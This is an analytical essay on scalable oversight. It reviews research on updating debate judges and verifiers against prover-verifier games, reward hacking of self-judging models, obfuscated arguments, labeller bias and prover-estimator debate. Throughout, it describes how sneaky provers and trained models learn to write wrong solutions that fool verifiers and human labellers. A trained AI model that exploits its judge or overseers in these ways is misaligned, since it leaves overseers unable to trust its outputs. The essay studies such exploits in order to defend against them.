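*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which a prover tries to convince a verifier and the verifier tries to give the right answer. The verifier does the judge's job, but there is no critic. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this game to train models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. The goal was to produce solutions that people could check easily, which required a verifier that was hard to fool.

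Depending on its instructions, the same model acts as either a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky prover, which should write wrong solutions that convince it. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so every attack comes with its correct label. The team trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

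Each round begins with the verifier. It reads pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and learns to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(z_{\text{right}}) - V(z_{\text{wrong}})\big) + \lambda V(z)^2$$

V is the verifier's score for a solution z, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The first term is 0.31 if the right solution scores one point more than the wrong one, and 1.31 if it scores one point less. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the scores close to zero.

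The verifier's weights then stay fixed while the prover learns by reinforcement learning. The algorithm takes a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracts their average score from each, which gives V′. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The top solution earns 1.5 if it is right, and the next earns −0.5 if it is wrong. The last two earn −1 even if they are right. An unconvincing right solution can therefore earn less than a fairly convincing wrong one, which seems strange for a prover meant to be helpful.

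Kirchner and colleagues also tried the more obvious reward, V if the solution suits the role and a penalty of −2 if it doesn't, but it worked less well. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but was slow to learn to make them convincing, and the number of training steps it needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently from round to round. The team suspects that the two provers had developed different styles. Throughout training, a very small classifier could tell which prover had written a solution, so the verifier could often identify wrong solutions by style without checking the mathematics. With the main reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last.

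A developer who updates a debate judge could run into the same problem if most of the wrong answers in the training data come from special attackers and most of the right ones from ordinary proposers. Collecting right and wrong answers from each policy should make this less likely.

At the end of each round, the team adds solutions from the new provers to the verifier's training data. Each previous round supplies an equal share of the data, and half of each prover's solutions are correct. The total number of solutions per problem stays the same. The team then resets the prover and verifier to their original weights, so only the training mixture carries over to the next round.

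### What changed over the rounds

In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more steps to write wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. Because this could have been a side effect of one model playing both roles, the team trained separate attackers that were only sneaky, using three different rewards, against verifiers from five rounds. These attackers also generally took longer to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the initial round. A verifier ten times smaller remained exploitable by two of the three attacks until round 4.

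These attackers are similar to the held-out attackers needed to test a debate judge. The result is good evidence that repeated updating can make attacks harder, at least on easy mathematics with known answers. A longer or different attack might still have succeeded, so the result doesn't show that the larger verifier had no exploits left, and Kirchner and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The verifier's size mattered a lot. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The team suggests that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although poor training settings could also explain both failures. If the suggestion is right, it is a problem for developers who want to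 use a copy of the debaters' model as the judge.

The attacks that succeeded also changed. Early in round 1, a wrong solution to a problem about selling lemonade earned a high score while discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the pressure that relatives might put on the seller. In round 3, the sneaky prover calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Every step was sensible except that it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons needed from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. When GPT-4 rated short passages from the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose as training went on, but each solution still had at least one very poor passage. This change may help debate, since a critic can point out one false division in very few words.

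The helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round but remained below that of a prover trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues also collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 people, who had up to 45 seconds per solution. People found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge after later rounds, and by the end they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions. But solutions from the prover trained only for correct answers had become much harder to check. The study excluded problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round, so it provides little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

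The evidence on the sneaky prover is much weaker. People became worse at spotting its errors over the rounds, which would suggest that attacks on a small verifier also work on humans. But this finding comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have become tired, or they may have improved with practice, which would make the measured decline smaller than the real one. The team labels the pilot as potentially flawed.

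### When the prover only tries to please the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues brought the prover's incentives closer to a debate proposer's by dropping the two roles and rewarding it only for the verifier's score. They call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from every stage of the run, added them to the verifier's data and started again.

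The prover generally took longer to reach this collapse in later rounds, although one verifier, with 0.1% of the prover's compute, had some setbacks. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute improved the most. This is probably the best available evidence that a developer can repeatedly collect exploits from ordinary judge hacking and use them to delay the next ones.

However, the improvement didn't always carry over to other attacks, as later verifiers were only sometimes harder for sneaky provers to fool. So if a developer updates the judge only on exploits from its own debate runs, the judge may cope with those runs but still be fooled by a model that is deliberately trying to get a wrong answer accepted. The pilot also found no significant improvement in people's ability to check the solutions, although its flaws make this result hard to interpret.

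### Keeping the prover accurate

Training against a verifier can reduce accuracy, because the prover has to solve the problem and satisfy the verifier at the same time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that final accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment was 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone.

Kim and Lee separate solving a problem from making the solution checkable. They first train a solver to get the right answer, then freeze its weights. A translator rewrites the solver's work so that the verifier can check it, and is penalized if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator, which has the correct answer, tries to justify a different one. The solver and translators used Llama 2 7B and the verifier used Qwen2 1.5B, both old and small by current standards.

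After eight rounds, the translated solutions were right in 56.9% of cases, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit. They stopped the ordinary game at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score in the time allowed. They also acknowledge that the prover in that game may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

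They also report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily, and one of their examples raises doubts. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The honest translator's final version calculates today's figure as 126 and then answers 168, having dropped the addition that would expose a false answer. The sneaky translator follows the same steps but answers 126.

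For debate, a developer could similarly hold the proposer's answer fixed and train only how it presents its argument. Updating the judge would then do less damage to the proposer's mathematics. But the proposer would also learn nothing new about mathematics from the debate, so this would suit developers who want checkable answers more than those who use debate to improve the answers.

### How often to update the judge

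In one of Anil and colleagues' toy tasks, the prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and sends one of 16 symbols. It is trained to make the verifier answer 1, whatever the bit is, but one symbol is available only when the bit is 1. A robust verifier answers 1 only when it receives that symbol. For this task, the team updated the verifier five times for every update to the prover, which made training more stable.

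In the other task, the verifier has to find the colour of a plus sign in a small picture but can look at only part of the picture, and the prover tells it where to look. The team began with one verifier update for each prover update. Once the verifier had been more than 75% accurate for 20 steps in a row, they gradually gave the prover more updates, up to 15 for each of the verifier's. They reasoned that a verifier that learns too slowly at the start may learn to ignore the prover, whereas a nearly robust verifier benefits from a stronger attacker. Kirchner and colleagues' rounds also grew longer when they ended each one only after the sneaky prover had succeeded.

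These ratios can't be applied directly to a debate judge, which has no simple rule to discover, but the speed at which exploits spread gives a rough interval between updates. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with a single policy, exploits took off after 234 to 804 rewarded uses. An exploit rewarded three times per step would reach those totals after about 78 to 268 steps, or after about 47 to 93 steps if the rate grew by 2% per step. On these assumptions, an update every 40 steps would come in time, while an update every 100 steps could be too late.

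Frequent updates leave fewer examples for retraining the judge, though. After 40 steps at a constant rate, the exploit has appeared in 120 rewarded answers. If the developer knows the correct answer to only a tenth of the questions, they can identify about 12 of those as false accepts. That may be too few to retrain the judge, especially since the developer also needs honest examples that look similar. To get enough, the developer could search for more examples of the exploit outside the training run.

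Developers can instead wait until an attack succeeds and then update the judge, as Kirchner and colleagues did. Waiting gives the verifier plenty of examples, and it did no lasting harm in their experiment because they discarded the prover after each round. Developers who want to keep the same debaters can't wait as long. If a proposer has almost stopped writing honest solutions by the time the judge learns to reject the exploit, all its answers to a question may fail, leaving it no reward to learn from.

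More updates don't guarantee a better judge either. In the picture task, the verifier's robustness fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best against directly optimised messages, from the best of four runs. Under this attack, 99% of that checkpoint's acceptances were correct, compared with none for a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover. Choosing the best checkpoint makes the method look more dependable than it was. A developer should save the judge at regular intervals, choose between the saved versions using one set of attackers, and test the chosen version with a different set.

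### Replaying old attacks and restarting the models

If the judge trains only on the latest attacks, it may forget how to recognise earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues give every previous round the same share of the verifier's data, whereas Kim and Lee double the share with each round. With five rounds of attacks, the two rules give:

| Source of the attacks | Equal shares | Doubling shares |
|---|---|---|
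| Latest round | 20% | 52% |
| One round earlier | 20% | 26% |
| Two rounds earlier | 20% | 13% |
| Three rounds earlier | 20% | 6% |
| First round | 20% | 3% |

Doubling lets the verifier adapt faster to new attacks, but old ones soon almost disappear from the training data. After many rounds, an attack from ten rounds ago would make up about 0.05% of the data. Equal shares also shrink, but much more slowly. A sensible compromise might be to favour recent attacks while keeping a minimum number of examples of every known exploit, but none of these experiments compared the options.

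The choice can decide whether updating works at all. The replay shares were the main setting Kirchner and colleagues tuned, and they chose the values for one verifier size based on whether robustness rose over the rounds. Their results therefore show that a workable mixture exists, but not that a developer would find it on the first attempt. Tuning the shares for a debate judge would require several complete training runs and a reliable way to measure robustness in each.

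Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee, and Hammond and Adam-Day all restarted their models in every round. Anil and colleagues kept training the same ones, as did Anthropic. Restarting the attacker makes rounds easier to compare, because it always begins with the same abilities and habits. If it needs 1,000 steps to fool one judge and 3,000 to fool the next, the second judge is probably better. An attacker that continues from the previous round might be slow only because it has to unlearn an old trick. Restarting the judge also stops the damage from a bad update accumulating, as long as the faulty examples don't stay in the data.

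Restarting the debaters each round takes a lot of compute. Five rounds of 300 steps take 1,500 steps of debate training, but the final debaters have trained for only 300. For large models, it may be more practical to keep the main debaters and restart only a pair of smaller attackers before each judge update. Those attackers would miss any exploit that only the larger debaters could carry out, so the developer would still have to collect attacks from the main run.

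### A reward that changes during training

Every update to the judge changes the debaters' rewards. An argument that won by 1.5 points under Anthropic's scoring might lose by 0.5 after an update. This reversal is intended if the argument contained an exploit, but changing rewards also complicate training.

Under GRPO, the debaters' update stays the same if the judge becomes equally stricter with all the answers in a group. For example, scores of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 lead to the same update as 0.50, 0.25 and 0. But if the old judge scored half the answers in a group and the new judge scored the rest, some would look better merely because of which judge scored them. The developer should therefore score each group with a single version of the judge. Algorithms such as PPO, which Kirchner and colleagues used, commonly learn to predict the reward, and those predictions will be out of date for a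 while after each update to the judge.

Updating the judge also makes the reward curve hard to interpret. If the proposer's average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6 after an update, the proposer may have got worse, or the judge may have stopped accepting an exploit or started rejecting good answers. To tell these apart, the developer can have both the old and the new judge score the same saved debates on questions with known answers. Matches between new and old debaters, like those Kenton and colleagues ran, would show whether the debaters have become more persuasive, but not whether they have become more honest.

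### Updating the judge or relying on the critic

Kenton and colleagues expect debate with a frozen judge to scale better than continual updating, because the debaters' own model supplies the critic that helps the judge. A critic can also respond to a new attack in the same debate without labels, whereas an updated judge learns only from attacks that someone has already noticed and labelled.

This argument is strong when the judge can understand the critic's objection and weigh it properly. It is weaker for flaws that affect how the judge reads the critic, such as the preference for long critiques in Kenton and colleagues' own judge. A more capable critic would presumably be better at exploiting that preference as well as at finding errors. Updating the judge could remove the preference.

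The two approaches are compatible, and Michael and colleagues proposed them together. A combined system could use the critic to deal with errors in particular answers and update the judge only for tricks that recur across many questions. This would reduce the need for labels, since a trick that works everywhere will show up on questions with known answers. Michael and colleagues add that developers should not weaken the dishonest debaters in training, for example by using only models already trained to be honest. Otherwise, successful forms of dishonesty might not emerge until models are much more capable, and honest debaters would not have learned to answer them.

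Each update would still disturb the critic, which may have spent hundreds of steps learning which objections persuade the old judge. Some of those objections will have been sound. If the new judge discounts them, the critic may stop using them, and false accepts could rise even though the judge has become more accurate on saved transcripts. Testing this would require four training runs, one for each combination of a frozen or updated judge with or without a critic. Each final judge would then need to be tested against new attackers. Hammond and Adam-Day come closest to this experiment. They updated the judge both in debate and in protocols without opposing debaters, but their main comparison didn't include a frozen judge.

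## Who decides what the judge should have said?

Retraining a judge requires transcripts labelled with the correct verdicts, and someone has to supply those verdicts. Kirchner and colleagues could take them from known answers, but developers want to use debate training on questions without known answers. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. They point out that a developer with correct labels for such a task could reward the proposer directly and would not need a judge.

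The labels therefore have to come from easier tasks, from people or from other models. All of these sources produce some wrong labels, and retraining can't remove a mistake that the labeller shares with the judge.

### Labels from questions with known answers

A developer can retrain the judge on mathematics or programming problems, where answers can be checked, and hope that the repair carries over to harder questions. This seems likely for exploits that have nothing to do with the subject, such as claiming approval that was never given. But some exploits will never appear on checkable tasks. A proposer recommending a research project might rely on a weak analogy or selective evidence, which it has little opportunity to do in competition mathematics.

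It is also hard to tell whether a repair has carried over to the hard task, because nobody can measure performance there directly and the developer has to predict it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the forum version of a 2026 paper on using AI agents for alignment research, describes this as a central difficulty of relying on generalisation. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to tasks without checkable answers the most critical question their results leave open. They expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions than in mathematics.

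Even in mathematics, the label covers only the final answer. Suppose a proposer makes two errors that cancel out, and the critic correctly points out one of them. The answer is right, so the label is "accept", and retraining on this transcript teaches the judge to overrule a valid objection. Kenton and colleagues describe a related difficulty. A judge that finds a flaw in the reasoning may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the final answer is still right, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

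### Spending the labels on the critic or the judge

Labels on checkable problems could also train the critic to help the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training only the critic, using solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment, the critic classified each solution as right or wrong and earned reward when it matched the true answer. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other, the critic could defend or attack the solution, and it earned reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading its comments. This reward rose only slowly. The team suggests that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely.

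The critic's model could evidently learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the slow progress probably came from difficulty in conveying this to the judge. If so, the labels might help more if the developer used them to retrain the judge, for example on debates where the critic was right and the judge ignored it. The classification experiment is mildly encouraging, because it amounted to training a judge from labels.

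However, the model that learned to classify was the stronger debater model, not the actual judge, Flash Lite. It also assessed solutions from a proposer that wasn't learning to fool it. A better test would retrain Flash Lite on labelled debates and then see whether a critic learns more quickly to convince it. Retraining should help a lot if Flash Lite merely resists changing its verdict, but may help much less if it can't follow the mathematics.

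### Human verdicts on whole debates

People can label debates on the real task, as Michael and colleagues proposed. These labels can correct a judge whose criteria don't match what people want. They can also correct a judge that is fooled by a trick any reader would notice, such as a fake message from the judge, but not one fooled by a trick that also works on people.

Those tricks are likely to make up a growing share of what remains. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), the paper behind the forum post, argues that optimisation concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument is about AI-written research, but it applies equally to debaters. Each time people label the exploits they notice and the developer retrains the judge, training pushes the debaters further towards the exploits people miss. The paper adds that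 AI errors may not resemble human ones, so reviewers' experience of human mistakes may not help them much.

People also have time to read only a small share of the debates, so it matters which ones the developer picks. A random sample of a thousand would contain about ten examples of a trick that debaters use 1% of the time. Picking debates that split the judge's eight votes would show where the judge is unsure, but would miss a trick that wins all eight. People should therefore also label some debates in which all eight votes agreed.

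### Human verdicts on the last small claim

People don't have to label whole debates if the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small claim, as in Irving and colleagues' original game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to one call to a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

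Such labels are cheaper and probably more accurate than verdicts on whole debates, and a developer could train a judge to imitate them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. One key assumption is that human verdicts, or a model's imitation of them, are reliable enough on the claims that debates reach.

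That last condition is demanding, because the debaters influence which claims those are. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, starts by assuming that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of claims. It then distinguishes the claims people ordinarily encounter from those that trained debaters present. Suppose people misjudge 1% of ordinary claims. If the debaters learn to end half of their debates on claims from that 1%, half of the human labels will be wrong, even though people are no worse at judging than before.

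The post proposes making debate robust to such errors by letting the critic overturn the human verdict on claims of its choice, up to a fraction ε of all claims. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the proposer can then win only with an argument that survives that many errors. One commenter objected that the critic could use all its overrides on the few claims that matter to the question, so even a true answer might lose.

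Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without ground truth. One reply was to pay for better verdicts on a sample of claims, for instance from a team of experts with more time, and compare them with the ordinary ones. This gives some idea of ε if the developer knows which distribution of claims to sample from, but it can't reveal errors the experts also make.

### Flaws that nobody can find

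Checking small claims helps only if the debate reaches the false one. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that it often doesn't. In their debates between people, many on physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a serious error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

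Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a large number designed to be hard to factor, has any prime factors. The honest debater can show that it does with a test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which one would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that the proof behind the honest debater's test must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. In their physics debates, they saw no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest arguments.

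Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, including one false step that invalidates the conclusion. A labeller who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, they see only correct steps, as they would in a sound argument. Unless they have another way to learn the answer, the debate then yields no usable training example, because labelling it "accept" would reward the exploit and labelling it "reject" on suspicion would be a guess.

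Sometimes the developer knows the answer independently of the argument, as with RSA-2048, and can safely label the argument "reject". But the label doesn't show which step was wrong. The judge might just learn to distrust long arguments in which everything depends on every step, and some honest arguments have that structure. In Barnes and Christiano's examples of honest physics arguments, writing out less than half of each argument took around 20 or 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on one of the final claims, which they considered probably unreasonable. Retraining on better labels can't help much when the transcript lacks the information the judge needs.

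### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. The proposer, whom they call the prover, splits its argument into subclaims. The critic becomes an estimator and gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right. It splits that subclaim again, and the process repeats until a person can check the claim. Apart from a factor that grows from round to round, the prover's reward in each round is

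$$a \times (z - p)$$

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and a is 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, z is the human verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, answers to the next subclaims are drawn at random using the estimator's own probabilities, and z is 1 if the claim follows from those answers and 0 if it doesn't. This tests whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. The prover also earns a small initial reward when its answer matches a draw from the estimator's opening probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

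Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If a person could check the chosen subclaim immediately, a prover that claimed this estimate was too low would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so it would gain nothing on average. In ordinary recursive debate, the critic would have to guess which subclaim was false and would usually lose.

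The protocol works only for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors coincide. In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug example and 1,000 for the ten-part claim. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too fragile, including some that both debaters know to be correct.

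It also assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim it might put forward, and that human verdicts on the final claims are correct. If people share a systematic error about those claims, the rewards will contain the same error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to future work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may not work well for questions that depend on many pieces of evidence, because it lacks a good method for combining evidence whose errors are correlated.

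The proof also needs labels. It shows that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided each claim splits into few subclaims. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.) But the proof constructs this estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which the paper acknowledges nobody could do in practice. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator from the game's rewards.

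Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried a version of this with small Llama models on reading-comprehension questions. They trained the estimator directly on subclaims labelled by stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a majority vote over several checks. In the main experiment, which used a one-billion-parameter model, they updated the estimator in every iteration, but its accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. They found the labels noisy and only weakly related to correctness. In one transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, so even a perfect labeller would have taught the estimator little about the original question. This is weak evidence against the protocol because the models were small and the debates short, and the study didn't test obfuscated arguments. It does show that labels from a stronger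 model are not automatically reliable.

### Labels from the judge itself

The judge's own verdicts are the easiest labels to get. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model learns from its own verdicts. (The paper is separate from the bias-aware training by Zhou, Huang and colleagues.) In each of two rounds, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and judged them itself. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning while it wrote its answers, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers to exploit. Zhou hid the correct answers from the model and used them only to measure the results.

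On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the run Zhou reports in most detail, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. These wrong answers were short and tidy, with faulty arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth hardly changed and accuracy rose by three percentage points, so the gap had widened because training rewarded the judge's approval.

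Zhou used the verdicts to train the model's answers, not to retrain a judge, but we can use the numbers to estimate what a retraining set for the judge would contain. Of 1,000 answers from the trained model, about 800 would be wrong, and the judge would label about 720 of those "accept". Retraining the judge on these labels would mostly reinforce its mistakes.

Labels from other models would be better but still poor. The table shows what share of the same model's wrong answers each judge accepted.

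| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger Qwen3 (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

None of the other judges were used in the training, but all of them accepted more wrong answers afterwards. When Zhou used the three-judge panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73% for the panel and from 56% to 85% for the larger Qwen judge, which was not on the panel. Liu and colleagues similarly found that an exploit learned against small judges also worked on GPT-4.1. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, especially when training has already made the answers look convincing.

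Making the judge work more slowly helped far more than making it bigger. Telling it to recompute the answer helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2%. It could already solve about 93% of these problems, but seeing a plausible answer first had swayed it. Zhou also rewarded the model according to a judge that solved each problem without seeing the answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training.

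This is an easy way to get good labels when the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare the answers. On other problems, it may not help at all. On programming problems, committing to a solution first helped a judge with eight billion parameters but slightly hurt one with 1.7 billion, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. In debate training, the judge is supposed to assess answers that it couldn't have found alone, so this method mainly adds easier questions with known answers.

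Zhou's figures also come from conditions that favour hacking. In a run where the model could reason and started 84% accurate, the judge's acceptance rate ended only about nine percentage points above the model's true accuracy. With Gemma as both the trained model and the judge, hacking appeared in three of five runs. None of the runs had a critic, and Zhou notes that an opponent might expose such errors.

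### When 5% of the labels are wrong

Most labelled datasets contain mistakes, and whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 debates, and in 1,000 of them the proposer admits to a mistake in an earlier draft and says it has fixed it. The admission makes the proposer sound careful, but these answers are right less often than the others. The labellers judge every debate correctly except for 500 of these, where they accept a wrong answer because of the admission. The table compares these 500 errors with 500 spread evenly over all the debates.

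| | Answers that are right | "Accept" labels if the errors favour the style | "Accept" labels if the errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 debates with a confession | 400 (40%) | 900 (90%) | 410 (41%) |
| 9,000 debates without one | 5,600 (62%) | 5,600 (62%) | 5,490 (61%) |

If the errors are random, the labels still show that a confession is a bad sign. If a share p of the answers in a group is right and a share e of labels is flipped at random, the share of the group labelled "accept" is e + (1 − 2e)p. When e is 5%, every difference between groups shrinks by a tenth, but none reverses. The judge can still learn the right lesson, though it needs somewhat more data.

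If the labellers' errors favour the style, the judge learns from their labels to favour it too. Suppose the labellers accepted 500 of 600 wrong answers that contained a confession, and the old judge accepted 60% of them. A judge that learns to reproduce the labels will accept 83%, so retraining will have strengthened the exploit.

The next round would probably be worse, because the proposer now earns more for confessing. If it confesses in half of 10,000 new debates and is wrong in 3,000 of those, labellers who are fooled at the same rate as before would produce 2,500 wrong labels, raising the error rate from 5% to 25%.

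Hiring more labellers reduces only random errors. If three labellers each make independent random mistakes 5% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if a confession has an 83% chance of fooling each of them, the majority will accept the wrong answer 93% of the time.

The usual test on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem either if the same people had labelled that data. A judge that accepted every answer with a confession and was right about everything else would agree with 99% of their labels, while a judge that was always right would agree with only 95%. A developer who chose the judge with the higher agreement would therefore pick the one that is easier to exploit.

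To find such a bias, the developer can mix in debates on questions with known answers and compare the labellers' mistakes across styles. In this example, the labellers would pass five out of six wrong answers that come with a confession and no wrong answers without one. A few dozen debates would be enough to show this difference. But the developer would have to think to compare answers with and without confessions, and the check would miss the bias if confessions persuade labellers only on questions they can't answer themselves.

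## Does the theory of games and learning predict a robust judge or endless cycling?

Even if a developer could label every attack correctly, repeated updates might still fail to produce a robust judge. The model may be too limited to resist every attack, whatever its weights, or the updates may circle around robust weights without settling on them. If the updates do reach robust weights, the developer may not be able to tell.

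Game theory and learning theory both study players who adapt to each other, so they have results on each of these problems. These results predict a robust judge under some conditions and endless cycling under others. Many of the conditions that favour a robust judge don't hold for language models, so the theory is better at explaining how updating can fail than at guaranteeing that it works.

### Letting the judge move first

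How well a judge does depends on which debaters it faces, and the debaters adapt to the judge. Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The others then respond as well as they can, and the leader chooses with that response in mind. If v is the judge and b(v) is the debaters' best response to it, a leading judge minimises

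$$L(v, b(v))$$

where L measures the judge's errors.

Suppose judge A gives the right verdict in 95% of debates between untrained debaters, but in only 40% once the debaters have trained against it. For judge B, the figures are 90% and 85%. A developer who tests only with untrained debaters would pick A. A Stackelberg leader chooses first and takes into account how others will respond, so a developer who thinks like one would pick B. This approach suits debate training in rounds, where the judge stays fixed while the debaters learn.

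### What the main theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the players in their game with helpful and sneaky provers are at a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the verifier leading, if and only if two properties hold, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of its solutions the full score of 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution that any prover could write.

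To prove this, first suppose the verifier is perfect. Its loss is then zero and neither prover can earn more by changing its solutions, so the game is at equilibrium. Now suppose instead that the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover could earn more by writing that solution, so it isn't playing its best response and the game isn't at equilibrium.

The second half of the proof assumes that the verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero. This assumption holds if the verifier can be any function, because one such function marks every solution correctly. But a network of limited size may be unable to represent that function. The best available verifier would then accept some wrong solutions, the sneaky prover would write them, and neither could improve. This would also be a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the judge would not be robust. The theorem therefore gives no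 reason to think that a robust judge exists within a particular type of model.

It also assumes that the provers can give any solution to any problem and that their rewards put the assigned role first. A correct solution must always earn the helpful prover more than a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. Debate training breaks this condition because the proposer's reward depends only on the verdict. Kirchner and colleagues note that their iterative Goodharting experiments break it for the same reason.

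The reward that worked best in their experiments also departs from the theorem, because it penalises correct but unconvincing solutions. The alternative follows the theorem more closely but worked less well, so a reward with the right equilibrium in theory can evidently be harder to train with.

### How the order of moves changes the outcome

Anil and colleagues show that the same players with the same goals can end up with either a good verifier or a useless one, depending on who commits first. They also vary when the players learn the problem and its correct answer, which gives eight orders in total. They assess these orders assuming that a perfect verifier is available.

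| Order | What can happen at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before anyone sees the problem (two orders) | The verifier is always complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then both see the problem | The prover hides what it knows |
| Verifier sees the problem and answer before committing (four orders) | The verifier simply repeats the answer |

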